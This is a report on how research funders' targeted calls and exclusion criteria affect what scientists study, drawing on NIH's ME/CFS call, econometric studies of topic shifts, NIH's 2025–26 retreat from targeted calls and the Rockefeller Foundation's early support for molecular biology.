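# How funders' calls for proposals and exclusion criteria have shaped new research fields

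## What calls and exclusion criteria are, and how their effects are judged

Research funders are the government agencies, charities and companies that pay other people to do science. Most of them award money by competition. Researchers write proposals, reviewers rank them, and the funder pays for the best. A call for proposals is the document in which a funder opens such a competition and sets out what it wants to pay for, how much money there is and who may apply. An exclusion criterion is a rule about what the funder will not support. Few scientists can work for long without grants, so calls and exclusion criteria affect which questions people study, and funders have used them deliberately to start new fields and redirect old ones.

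### Open funding and targeted calls

Under open funding, also called investigator-initiated or response-mode funding, researchers propose their own topics. The grants system of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, began this way. In *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, Ginexi recounts how two NIH officials wrote to the dean of every American medical school in 1945 to ask for applications. Within a year, 77 universities held 264 grants worth $3.9 million.

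In a targeted call, or thematic call, the funder picks the topic and sets money aside for it. NIH calls this a request for applications (RFA), and foundations usually call it a request for proposals (RFP). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, describes each programme in a broad agency announcement (BAA). NIH also issues programme announcements, which are weaker because, as NICHD's *Concept Review by Council* explains, an ordinary programme announcement carries no specific commitment of funds, unlike an RFA. The "highlighted topics" that NIH has listed online since 2025 are weaker still. They describe research that NIH's institutes would like to see, but researchers apply through the open route.

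Targeted calls are the smaller part of the funding system. NICHD, NIH's child health institute, says that most of the applications it receives and funds are unsolicited. In *Outlining the Orientation Toward Socially Relevant Issues in Competitive R&D Funding Instruments*, Spinello, Reale and Zinilli (2021) sorted 146 public funding schemes in eleven Western European countries by their formal aims, using data from 2013 and 2014. They classed 69% as serving the general advancement of knowledge and a small minority as aimed at particular problems in society. These percentages are a rough guide, because they count schemes rather than money and 62 of the 146 schemes were British.

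NIH's recent move further towards open funding has prompted arguments for both open and targeted calls. Lorsch (2026), in *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape*, reports that the agency had more than 800 funding opportunities active at the start of 2025 and fewer than 500 at the end. Lorsch, who runs NIH's outside grants, argues that narrow calls can keep researchers from proposing unexpected ideas and may disadvantage those who cannot change direction quickly. Some calls drew no applications. Elizabeth Ginexi, who spent 22 years at NIH and helped to write such calls, replies in *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (2026) that they steer money to diseases and populations that researchers would otherwise pass over. Ginexi counts newly published announcements rather than active ones, and these fell much more steeply, from 756 in 2024 to 120 in 2025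 and 14 in 2026 up to the middle of March. The two positions are partly compatible, because targeted calls can be a small share of NIH's budget and still provide most of a small field's funding.

### One call from draft to award

A call that NIH issued in 2017 on myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), a disabling long-term illness of unknown cause, is unusually well documented. Before then, researchers could apply through open programme announcements for ME/CFS, but these had no reserved money (NIH, 2014). CFSAC, a federal advisory committee on the illness, wanted a request for applications (RFA), and its background paper argued that the field had to attract more highly qualified investigators (CFSAC, 2014). NIH declined. In a reply published by HHS, its parent department, it reasoned that RFAs suit narrowly defined gaps in knowledge, and that too little was certain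 about the causes, diagnosis and treatment of ME/CFS for one to work.

The patient group MEAction reported in *NIH confirms RFAs will happen* that NIH reversed itself in March 2016 and confirmed it would issue requests for applications (RFAs), after its director had promised to increase funding. NIH (2016) then asked the public about gaps and barriers in the research, while a working group from 24 of its institutes, centres and offices planned the programme.

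Before a sponsor publishes an RFA, it normally has to get a panel of outside advisers to approve a short outline, called the "concept". The concept can settle much of the call's content. The Cancer Letter's *NCI BSA approves 11 new and reissue concepts, defers one* describes a call on ageing and cancer whose concept set the yearly budget, the likely number of awards and the kind of review panel, and required every application to include a model of ageing and cancer.

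NIH published the ME/CFS call in January 2017. According to Whittemore (2017), in *NIH Update*, letters of intent came in April, full applications in May, and review was due in July. The call covered broad topics: causes, subtypes, the course of the disease over time, and possible targets for treatment. The format was much narrower, since NIH wanted collaborative research centres and a data centre to serve them. Applicants had only four months to assemble a centre. NC TraCS's *February grant tip*, advice from a North Carolina research support office, warns that applicants who first hear of a call when it is published have to scramble for a project, a team and preliminary data, and often don't produce their best work. NIH still received ten applications, according to a count that Health Rising, a website about the illness, obtained from a freedom-of-information request.

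The funder's choices also affect the last stages, review and award. Whoever picks the panel has some influence over what counts as good. Spinello and colleagues assume that selection criteria and the mix of academics and outsiders on a panel can pull a scheme away from its declared aim, and they cite earlier work in which academic reviewers resisted criteria of social relevance. An editorial from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attached to Ginexi's testimony to a US House task force, *Statement of Dr. Elizabeth Ginexi, Ph.D* (2026), describes how NIH has traditionally made awards. Expert reviewers score each proposal, and the institute funds them in order of score, with rare exceptions, until the budget runs out. Ginexi testified that NIH's leadership has since dropped the score thresholds and that political appointees now overrule reviewers. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to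 Peer Review Practices* (2026) also cut the share of applications that most panels discuss from about half to 30–35%, and the agency may fund proposals from the undiscussed middle third.

From the ten ME/CFS applications NIH chose three research centres and one data centre.

### What funders rule out

Exclusion criteria differ in what they shut out:

- A topic: Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, mention the limits that US legislators and agencies have set on cloning research.
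- A method: NIAID's *September 2024 Trans-Divisional Council-Approved Concepts* (2024) include a career award from NIH's infectious disease institute whose holders may not use it to run an independent clinical trial.
- A material: from 2001 the US government paid for work on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines predated a cut-off date.
- An applicant: NIAID's *June 2017 Trans-Divisional Council-Approved Concepts* (2017) include a small-grant competition open only to people who already hold certain NIAID career awards.
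- Advocacy: since 1996 Congress has forbidden the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend injury-prevention money on promoting gun control.
- Work too close to current practice: DARPA's announcements commonly turn away research that would bring only small improvements on what people already do.

A requirement can exclude applicants even if it isn't worded as an exclusion. The rule about models in the ageing and cancer call, for example, excluded everyone without such a model.

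The effect of not issuing a call is harder to judge than the effect of a written exclusion. A written exclusion has a date and a wording, so a historian can compare the years before and after it, but nobody keeps a record of the calls that a funder did not write. No rule kept ME/CFS researchers from applying to NIH before 2017, yet by Health Rising's count, eleven years had passed since the last major funding opportunity for the illness. A historian may also blame the funder for a gap that has other causes. Frickel and colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious US universities about work they regarded as off limits. The researchers described unwritten rules, learned by watching colleagues get into trouble, more often than formal ones. One worked only with mice and flies because experiments on primates might attract violent activists. Alcohol researchers said that trials teaching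 alcoholics to drink in moderation were politically taboo. The interviewers chose disciplines to show the range of such experiences, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

### How researchers respond

A researcher whose topic a funder has just favoured or shut out has four options. One is to change topic. Health Rising took the ten ME/CFS applications as a sign that groups from outside the usual circle were entering the field. Another is to relabel, describing work they would have done anyway in the terms of the call. Relabelling takes little effort and is hard to detect, because a relabelled proposal uses the same words as a sincere one.

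The researcher can also find other money. According to RTI International's *Research Centers*, the Columbia University team that won one of the three centres first came together to answer an earlier NIH call about a virus supposedly linked to ME/CFS, then carried on with other support. Some work needs no grant. Frickel and colleagues describe people living near industrial plants who sampled the air with their own equipment. The remaining option is to give up research or move to a country where funders have other rules.

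Application counts alone are not enough to establish whether researchers have left a field or sought funding another way. Health Rising reports that the number of individual ME/CFS applications NIH received fell from 26 in 2015 to 13 in 2016 and 8 in both 2017 and 2018. Some of the missing applicants may have quit the subject, while others may have worked on a centre bid or gone to private donors.

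### Neglect and maturity

Frickel and colleagues use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civil society groups consider potentially of broad benefit, but that is "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored". Their clearest case is the dispute over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes. Regulators and industry studied the chemicals one at a time to find the dangerous ones. Environmental groups answered that there were far too many for this to work, and that the neglected research was the search for substitutes for chlorine. What counts as undone therefore depends on whom one asks, so any charge of neglect has to be attributed to whoever makes it. They also found this split within the British breast cancer movement, where a minority of campaigners wanted more research on environmental causes while most backed the priorities of the established cancer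 charities.

Whether a call produced a lasting field is a separate question. The best-known sociological account of how new research programmes win acceptance is Frickel and Gross's *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005). They treat a new programme as something like a protest movement, a collective effort that meets resistance from established colleagues, and ask when it gains prestige and some institutional stability. Muehlhauser's summary of the theory, which he put to Frickel in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), lists four propositions. Movements are more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with their field's direction. They are more likely to succeed when they can get key resources such as funding and jobs, have places to meet recruits, and frame their ideas in ways that relate to the concerns of people already in the field. Understanding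 Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a philosopher's commentary, gives laboratories, conferences and academic departments as examples of these meeting places.

The cases that follow are judged by five signs of field maturity, adapted from this account. The first two, several independent funders and the presence of training and jobs, correspond to the resources. The third, shared venues and standards, corresponds to the meeting places. The fourth, use of the results by outsiders, is a stricter test than successful framing because people with no obligation to the field must find its results useful. The fifth, survival after the first funder leaves, corresponds to institutional stability.

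This list is the report's own, not one proposed by Frickel and Gross. They treat money and jobs as causes of success, whereas the list uses them as evidence of it. That is a little circular, so survival without the first funder deserves the most weight. Their theory also concerns movements that scholars start against resistance, while a field that begins with a funder's money may have met none. The theory is also provisional. Understanding Society calls it a set of generalisations that needs more about mechanisms, and Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies alone reveal little about the wider forces at work. A mature field is also not necessarily correct or useful.

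### Why growth after a call proves little

If papers on a topic double within five years of a funder's call, the call may have had nothing to do with the increase. Funders tend to pick topics that are already rising. Before NIH issued its ME/CFS call, for example, two federally funded reports had recommended more research and the agency's director had publicly promised money, so attention to the illness was already growing. Applicants, and especially winners, were often already moving toward the topic, as the Columbia team was. Names also change, so a count of papers that use a new term will include existing lines of work that have been renamed.

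Critics of a funder can make the same mistake. In *The NOFO Graveyard*, Ginexi reports that NIH's standard research grants fell by 20% in a single year, after Lorsch had said that fewer calls would not mean fewer awards. The fall counts against Lorsch's reassurance, but it does not show that cutting the calls caused it, and Ginexi acknowledges this by saying the drop is there "whatever the reason".

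Studying only famous successes makes the effects of calls even harder to judge. *Movement Emergence and Success*, a text on social movements, argues that researchers who study only the movements that took off will overestimate how often that happens and misunderstand why. It recommends comparing places where a movement could have arisen, including those where none did. For research funding, this means also studying calls that few people answered and promising topics that never had a call.

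When there is enough data, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two similar groups of researchers, only one of which can apply to a call. Suppose the eligible group publishes 100 papers a year on the topic before the call and 160 after it, while the other group goes from 100 to 130. Because the other group gained 30 papers without the call, the method attributes only 30 of the eligible group's 60 extra papers to it.

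Subtracting the ineligible group's change from the eligible group's gives an accurate estimate only if both would have changed by the same amount without the call. Researchers check this assumption by looking at whether the two groups changed at the same rate in the years before the call. If the funder chose its topic because the eligible group was already growing faster, the assumption fails and the estimate is too high. Even when the assumption holds, the subtraction does not remove the effect of relabelling, because only the eligible group has a reason to adopt the new vocabulary. Statistical studies of calls have to deal with both problems. A historian of a single programme seldom has a comparison group and has to rely on the order of events, what people wrote at the time, and what became of similar topics that no funder picked.

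## What targeted calls do to researchers' choice of topic

Four studies of targeted calls have comparison groups, chosen in different ways. They indicate that established researchers will change their topics only slightly for a grant, and that many drift back towards their earlier topics when it ends. The studies provide much weaker evidence on whether calls build fields, because fields also grow through students, collaborators and people who would otherwise have left.

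### The price of a change of topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, asked how much money it takes to get a biomedical scientist to work on something slightly different. "Slightly different" needed a number. Myers took one from the algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles in PubMed, its database of biomedical papers. The algorithm compares two texts topic by topic:

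Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

Here *a* is the statement of research objectives in an RFA, *b* is the abstract of one of the scientist's earlier papers, and *j* runs over all the topics that either might contain. The term λ grows with the number of times a topic occurs in a text, and *f* is how common the topic is across all texts. Two texts score highly when both often mention the same rare topics, so sharing the word "biofilms" raises the score much more than sharing "DNA".

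Myers then paired each of roughly 140,000 potential applicants with NIH's RFAs, which gave 20.2 million pairs, and recorded whether the scientist in each pair had applied to the call. The average probability was about one in 1,800. Myers modeled the decision to apply as a function of the scientist's similarity to the call, the call's budget and the number of rivals the scientist expected. Expected rivals can't be observed, and the actual number of applicants is a poor substitute because attractive calls draw more applicants, which would make competition itself seem to attract scientists. Myers instead predicted each person's probability of applying and, for each scientist, added up the probabilities of everyone else.

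With expected competition held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in similarity to a call increased the chance of applying three to six times as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in the call's budget, depending on how Myers scored similarity. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

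By comparing the two effects, Myers estimates that scientists would accept a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work only for about four times the expected funding. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can raise it by offering bigger grants or better odds.

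Myers illustrates a standard deviation with the example of a virologist who has just published a monkey trial of a Zika vaccine. A monkey trial of a dengue vaccine would be a close next project. A monkey trial of a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, would be about one standard deviation further away. The fourfold increase is therefore enough to move the virologist to a different virus, but with the same animal and much the same kind of experiment.

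NIH's awards were much less generous than that. Within the same research area and year, RFA awards were 8% to 22% larger than open awards, depending on which costs Myers counted and whether he compared grants to the same scientist. Unless the odds of winning were also several times better, the extra money was enough to attract people who already worked close to the topic, but few others.

The fourfold figure has a weakness that Myers discusses. In theory, if changing topic cost nothing, scientists would enter whichever competition paid better until expected payments were equal, so a lasting difference measures the cost of changing topic. But the difference also includes anything else that scientists dislike about RFAs. NIH staff told Myers that they used RFAs to fill "portfolio gaps", and a former director of NIH's mental health institute listed among their purposes to "open up fields that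 have been relatively neglected". If scientists had avoided those fields because the problems were dull or intractable, the method would overstate the cost of changing topic. It could also understate the cost, because members of Congress ask NIH for work on particular diseases, often ones where there are good scientific opportunities, and scientists may like those topics better than average.

A scientist who changes topic may need new equipment, and a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. The scientist also loses some of the benefit of experience. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) analysed nearly a million biomedical papers and found that teams with more previous work on a paper's topic were more likely to produce a highly cited one. This is a correlation, and Alnor also reviews work in which physicists who changed direction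 more over a career gained more citations.

Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, report Myers's finding that grant winners at first published papers very similar to the RFA's objectives, but that the similarity declined again within a few years. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary of an earlier draft of Myers's study, similarly reports that many winners returned to their main interests when the award ended. Dinerstein quotes the draft's conclusion that lasting change would probably need "much larger, sustained levels of investments".

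### Separating the effect of applying from the effect of the money

Measuring a grant's effect on choice of topic requires knowing what the winners would have worked on without it. Applicants who lost are the obvious comparison. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, had records of winners and losers from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which issues RFA-type calls. They added a third group, scientists in the same fields who could have applied but didn't. The paper's 2023 version used 21 calls from 2011 to 2018.

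A call could shift research in two ways. The funding effect comes from the money and the promises winners make to get it. The application effect comes from writing the proposal, which leads applicants to read about the topic, think up projects and find partners. Rejected applicants experience only the application effect, so a difference-in-differences calculation can separate the two. In this invented example, scores from 0 to 100 measure how closely each group's papers match the text of a call.

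| Group | Before the call | After the call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 32 | 44 | +12 |
| Rejected applicants | 30 | 41 | +11 |
| Non-applicants | 29 | 33 | +4 |

Winners gained 12 points, rejected applicants 11 and non-applicants 4. Non-applicants gained without applying or receiving a grant, so the topic was probably becoming more popular anyway, and looking only at winners would overstate the call's effect. Rejected applicants gained 7 points more than non-applicants, which is the estimated effect of applying. Winners gained only 1 point more than rejected applicants, which is the estimated effect of funding. The two effects add up to 8 points, the difference between winners and non-applicants.

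In the Swedish data, applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than matched non-applicants did. Mancuso and Broström found that winners and rejected applicants moved at similar rates, with no significant difference between them. Differences in how much the groups published afterwards did not explain the result. In the earlier version of the study, the lack of any extra shift among winners was most striking for men and junior researchers.

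There are at least three ways to read this. One is that applying changes what researchers go on to do, so the call had its effect on rejected applicants as well as winners. Mancuso and Broström point out that a rejected applicant may find other money for the project or carry out a cheaper version. They also cite Ayoubi and colleagues, who studied 775 applicants to a Swiss scheme for interdisciplinary work and found that they published more afterwards than comparable non-applicants, whether or not they had won.

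The second possible explanation is selection. Applicants may already have been moving toward the topic and applied because funding was available. The usual check on earlier years would detect a steady shift of that kind, but would miss a scientist who had a new idea shortly before seeing the call. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have fully separated selection from the effect of the call.

Relabelling is the third possibility, as it is for the first AI safety grants in 2015. It could explain the findings of the 2023 version, which measures similarity by comparing the words of the call with those of the publications. But relabelling is a less convincing explanation for the rejected applicants, who had much less reason to use the funder's words in papers after being turned down than in their proposals, unless they hoped to apply again.

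The lack of a significant difference between winning and losing applicants does not rule out a small funding effect. Comparing the two groups also cannot show the total effect of the funder's money, because without money to compete for, few researchers would have applied, so there would have been little effect from applying.

### Targeted grants compared with open ones

Funders usually choose between a targeted grant and an open one, rather than between a targeted grant and none. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, compared the two by matching holders of targeted grants with similar holders of open ones. Their study covered 10,475 grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience in the UK.

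They grouped each person's papers into topics by the pattern of citations, then compared the mix of topics before, during and after the grant. Because this measure doesn't depend on vocabulary, a physicist would have to cite a different literature, not just add a fashionable phrase to an abstract, to appear to have changed topics.

Holders of targeted grants shifted their interests slightly more than holders of open grants. When the money ran out, both groups tended to move back towards their earlier topics. Madsen and Nielsen found no evidence that targeted grants made researchers' topics more diverse, and they call the link between such funding and researchers' direction "ambiguous". Everyone in the study had won a grant, so it doesn't estimate what they would have done without one. Matching also accounts only for measurable differences, and researchers who were already inclined to change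 topics may have been more willing to answer a targeted call.

Researchers with open grants, who had chosen their own projects, also went back to their usual work. The targeted group's return is therefore not enough to conclude that they had been doing what the funder wanted and stopped as soon as they could. Part of the pattern may be that a project takes researchers some way from their usual work and then ends.

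The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work, found even less of a difference. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* analyses programmes at the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation, using everything that the leaders of funded projects published before, during and after their grants. Changes of topic were gradual under both targeted and open funding, and there was no clear evidence that targeted funding led to larger or more abrupt changes.

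Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, so the researchers seem to have delivered what they promised. The focus of their other papers changed much less. This difference may explain an apparent conflict with an earlier conference abstract from the project, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. Its preliminary results suggested "a close alignment" between targeted funding and publishing. The abstract covered 100 targeted programmes with more than 10,000 grants and 70 open programmes with more than 80,000, and included a third funder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation. A funder that counts only the papers that acknowledge its grants will nearly always conclude that its programme changed what researchers study.

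### Does it follow that calls do not work?

For one kind of call, the evidence roughly suggests that researchers take the money and carry on as before. A single grant lasting a few years seems unlikely to permanently change what established scientists work on, so a funder should probably not expect one competition to do so.

The broader conclusion has several weaknesses, starting with the measurements. The British and the Norwegian and Swiss studies measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work, but not whether they moved towards the funder's topic. If 100 researchers with open grants each moved ten points in different directions, and 100 researchers on a targeted programme each moved ten points towards the same neglected disease, the average distance would be identical. Yet only the targeted programme would have given the disease a research community. In the Swedish study, which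 did measure movement towards the call, applicants moved towards it.

All these comparisons also follow people who had published before the grant, because they need earlier papers to compare with later ones, and this makes newcomers hard to see. If ten professors win grants on a topic, train two doctoral students each and then return to their old interests, a study of the professors will show no lasting shift, but there may be 20 young researchers who know the topic and little else. None of the four studies establishes how often this happens. The one relevant figure in Myers's data is discouraging, since people whom NIH classed as new investigators submitted 19.5% of the RFA applications examined for productivity, against 25.9% of the open ones. That classification is based on people's history with NIH grants, though, so it leaves out the students and postdocs whom a winner hires and does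 not identify established scientists who are new to the topic.

A call may also keep researchers in a field they would otherwise have had to leave. Myers found that the scientists most likely to apply were already close to the topic, and for them a successful grant produces no shift. Whether that money was wasted depends on what they would have done without it. If rejected applicants had drifted away from the topic while funded ones stayed, the Swedish comparison should have shown a funding effect, and on average it didn't. This is fair evidence that the Swedish grants weren't keeping people on their topics, but it may not apply to a small field with one main funder, where rejected applicants have nowhere else to go. Measures based on papers also can't show the topic of someone who has stopped publishing.

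Calls can also affect more than researchers' choice of topic. RoRI cautions that its findings do not mean targeted funding is ineffective, and that its analysis did not capture patents, contracts or exchanges with people outside universities, which some targeted programmes exist to produce. Carayol and Lanoë's 2017 study of French grants, as Mancuso and Broström summarise it, found that researchers on thematic programmes widened their circle of co-authors more than those on open grants, although papers from the open grants had more citations. Myers concludes in the published article that more productive scientists applied for targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. If those scientists were already working on a neglected topic, their additional papers would enlarge its literature even though nobody had changed topic.

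These reasons to doubt the sweeping conclusion are not evidence that calls succeed. A funder can always say that its programme's benefits lie somewhere nobody has measured. The claims about students, survival and collaboration can be tested with hiring records, career histories and co-author networks. Evaluating each programme against its own objectives, as RoRI advises, would be a start. Averages over dozens of programmes may hide a few that had large effects.

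### NIH's retreat from targeted calls

While this evidence was accumulating, NIH, the largest user of RFAs, stopped issuing most of them. New announcements averaged just over 700 a year from 2012 to 2023. Ginexi counted 756 in 2024, 120 in 2025 and 14 in 2026 by 15 March, using NIH's archives and Grants.gov, the US government's website for grant competitions.

Other sources support the scale of the fall. Ginexi notes that Lorsch, writing for NIH, gave a historical range of 600 to 850 announcements a year. The journal *Science* counted three announcements from 20 January to 26 March 2025, compared with 147 in the same weeks of 2024.

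Fourteen announcements in 74 days puts 2026 on pace for about 70, around 90% below historical norms. Ginexi writes that the year would end 98% below them at its current pace, but that figure compares ten and a half weeks with full years. The totals cover every kind of announcement, not only RFAs, and so include ones for open and training grants and ones with no reserved money.

NIH said that in 2026 it would limit "highly specific" funding announcements and rely more on broad ones, aiming not to reduce anyone's opportunity to submit their own ideas. Its institutes may still issue targeted calls where there is "strong programmatic need".

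Ginexi objects that the institutes still find such needs but cannot get their calls published. Approval within an institute used to take weeks or a few months. Ginexi reports that a call must now also pass political appointees in the NIH director's office and the health department, and more recently the White House budget office, which takes at least six months. Institutes first post a planned call on Grants.gov as a "forecast". They posted 391 forecasts in 2025 and opened 120 of them to applications. That leaves 271, but elsewhere in the same essay Ginexi gives the number in limbo for that year as 151 and does not explain the difference. In *The NIH Forecast Graveyard, Revisited* (2026), Ginexi later counted 289 forecasts still waiting on 12 August 2026 and had documented another 55 that NIH had archived.

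NIH describes forecasts as informational and warns that some may never become calls. That general caution is reasonable, but it does not explain why so many forecasts have not become calls. The backlog suggests that the institutes wanted more targeted calls than the new system has let through. It does not prove that political reviewers blocked each one, since an institute may also drop a plan because its budget or priorities have changed.

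Instead of the calls, researchers have parent announcements, which are standing invitations for each type of open grant, and the list of highlighted topics, each of which "may or may not have dedicated funding". NIH's *Introducing Highlighted Topics* (2025) describes this arrangement and the move of the remaining targeted calls to Grants.gov from October 2025. NIH is extending the approach to clinical trials, with broad announcements organised by type of trial instead of disease.

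The budget did not shrink along with the calls. The Association of American Medical Colleges, in *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), found that NIH committed all its money by the end of both the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, but made fewer awards for both research projects and training. A small field has lost the assurance that part of the budget was set aside for it.

The four studies partly support both sides of the argument over this policy. If calls mostly fund researchers who are already close to the topic, and who would have applied for an open grant anyway, NIH can drop many calls without much changing. The Swedish results also offer some hope for highlighted topics. If writing a proposal is what shifts researchers toward a topic, a published list might have some of the same effect as a call, provided it gets them to write one. But the Swedish applicants were competing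 for reserved money, and nobody has shown that they would have written proposals without it.

NIH's backlog of forecast calls could help show whether targeted calls change what researchers study. It includes topics that institutes considered worth a call but that never got one. These are a better comparison for the published calls than topics no institute had picked. Researchers could follow both sets for several years and count how many people apply for funding on each topic, how many keep working on it and how many train students in it. They would first have to establish why some forecast calls were published and others were not. If officials approved calls on topics that were already popular, the comparison would have the same bias as older ones.

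## The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

In 1933 the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity in New York, began to concentrate its natural science funding on biology. Warren Weaver, who ran the programme, had trained in mathematics and physics and had never done a biological experiment. He wanted researchers to study living matter with the tools of physics and chemistry, and in 1938 he named this kind of work "molecular biology". He and a few colleagues visited laboratories and chose whom to fund, rather than issuing calls for proposals. The field went on to dominate the life sciences, and historians still disagree about how much of its success it owes to Weaver.

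### How the foundation settled on biology

Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976) uses the foundation's archives to explain why it started choosing research topics. In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities mostly paid for university buildings and endowments, partly because their trustees feared that critics would accuse them of "dictating the course of scientific research". One charity granted $16 million for the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, but only 1.6% went directly to research. Meanwhile American universities had grown so much that a fixed endowment could no longer influence all of them. Raymond Fosdick, the lawyer who reorganised the charities in 1928, wanted the new foundation to concentrate on research and let its officers choose the projects.

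Foundation officers also proposed fields other than biology. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who became director for natural sciences in 1930, proposed work on the science behind farming and forestry, but he resigned the next year. Max Mason, the foundation's president, replaced him with Weaver, an old colleague. Weaver's first plan, from autumn 1932, covered earth science, psychology, the structure of matter and statistics as well as biology. Mason cut nearly everything except "vital processes", as the programme was first called, and a small allowance for earth science. The narrow focus therefore came partly from Weaver's superiors.

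The Rockefeller Foundation explained its focus on biology in its *Annual Report 1934* (1934). Physics and chemistry already had the staff, facilities and public support to keep advancing. Biology had few links with industry and received less money, yet physical methods were starting to work on its problems.

### What lost its money

Before 1932 the Rockefeller charities had given the natural sciences nearly $44 million. Where they specified a field, the physical sciences got nearly four times as much as biology, according to Weaver's history of the programme in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958*. The new policy required projects to belong to a chosen field as well as be good science. The officers explained in the *Annual Report 1933* that they could no longer back projects "even because they are outstandingly good scientific projects".

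The change took time. This is how the division divided its money in 1934:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Physiology and endocrinology (the study of hormones) | $116,300 |
| Physical and chemical methods in biology | $108,050 |
| Genetics | $47,500 |
| Symposia on quantitative biology | $12,000 |
| Fellowships and small grants within the new programme | $245,000 |
| General aid to institutions, journals and fellowships | $428,760 |
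| Programmes the foundation was closing | $93,600 |

The first five rows make up the new programme and account for almost exactly half of the $1.05 million total. The last row consists of $58,600 for astronomy and meteorology and $35,000 for science departments at Chinese universities, which the foundation was moving to a separate China programme.

In December 1934 Fosdick completed a review for the trustees that led to deeper cuts. Kohler reports that the foundation ended support for earth science, abolished the "fluid" grants that universities could spend on any research, and trimmed national fellowships in mathematics, physical science and medicine. From 1929 to 1932 those national fellowships, which also covered biology, had cost $1.86 million, and fluid grants had made up most of another $1.63 million. Besides preferring biology, the foundation had to make cuts because the yield on its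 securities had fallen from 6.59% of their book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933.

Officers could still make exceptions for a proposal of unusual quality if it was unique enough not to set a precedent. Physicists got money for a large cyclotron this way in 1940. Weaver also thought meteorology promising and made modest grants for it between 1932 and 1940, but he could not persuade the trustees to give it even a minor programme, and he later counted the effort as a failure.

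### An officer in place of a call

Weaver's small team made 531 visits to 312 laboratories in the United States and 17 European countries in the programme's first three years, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's later account of its work with networks. Weaver kept a diary of his interviews, and the catalogue entry for 1935–36 in Empire ADC, a guide to archives in New York State, mentions a European tour that took up most of May 1935.

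Weaver at first relied on committees of the National Research Council, a body representing American scientists, to tell him whom to support. As he grew more confident, he sought out applicants himself. He usually gave grants of about $6,700 a year for three years, often shared between a biologist and a chemist or physicist. Each grant paid for a specific project, so he could check that the work fitted his programme, and Kohler writes that he often discreetly influenced the project's design. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics.

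Many of these grants paid for instruments and new techniques. In Uppsala, Theodor Svedberg studied proteins with an ultracentrifuge, which spun samples at up to 750,000 times the force of gravity so that large molecules sank at measurable speeds. At Columbia University, biochemists wanted to trace what happened to food after it passed through the wall of the gut, when nobody could distinguish its products from identical compounds already in the body. They built unusually heavy atoms into food molecules, fed the molecules to animals and looked for the heavy atoms in the animals' tissues. The foundation gave Columbia $22,500 in 1934 for research with heavy hydrogen.

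Weaver also paid to train researchers. About 1,400 held fellowships or scholarships in the natural sciences and agriculture between 1932 and 1958, most of them abroad. He considered a well-run fellowship programme "probably the safest and best money a foundation can spend".

Some eminent scientists disliked the approach. Simon Flexner, who directed the separate Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, warned Fosdick in 1934 that the plan would tempt scientists into the chosen areas for the sake of grants. Flexner thought he could point to projects shaped more by the foundation's plan than by what was feasible. The biochemist Henry Dakin asked for "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism". David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School and one of the trustees, favoured bringing physical science into biology but expected decades of slow work before it produced anything important.

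Fosdick kept the programme and took Edsall's advice to choose projects more strictly. He knew that Flexner had identified a real danger, and wrote that if a foundation announced an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. Laboratory visits offered some protection, because an officer who had seen a group's work before it asked for money was harder to fool with a relabelled proposal, but they did not guard against the officer's own enthusiasms.

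### From wool to nerve

In 1934 the foundation gave $4,800 for X-ray studies of the structure of tissues to William Astbury, a physicist who ran a textile laboratory at the University of Leeds. Astbury had passed X-rays through wool fibres and worked out how their molecules were arranged from the patterns on photographic film. He had concluded that wool is elastic because its main protein consists of long folded chains that open out like an accordion.

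By 1938 Astbury had extended his findings to myosin, a protein in muscle, and had begun exploratory work on nerve fibres and chromosomes. The foundation then awarded Leeds $51,000 over five years. It described the grant in its *Annual Report 1938* under the new heading "molecular biology".

Like the virologist in Myers's example, Astbury changed his material but kept his technique and much of his theory. He might have made the move without Weaver, because it had become clear that his methods worked on other tissues. But a textile department had little reason of its own to pay for research on nerves, so the grants probably made the move easier.

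Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), was also a physical scientist who already had the methods Weaver wanted. Mason had arranged a grant for Pauling's X-ray work on crystals by 1930, before Weaver arrived, and in 1934 the foundation gave Caltech $30,000 for chemistry. By 1938 Pauling had grants to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, according to History of Information's *Warren Weaver Coins the Term "Molecular Biology"*.

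### Did Weaver make the field?

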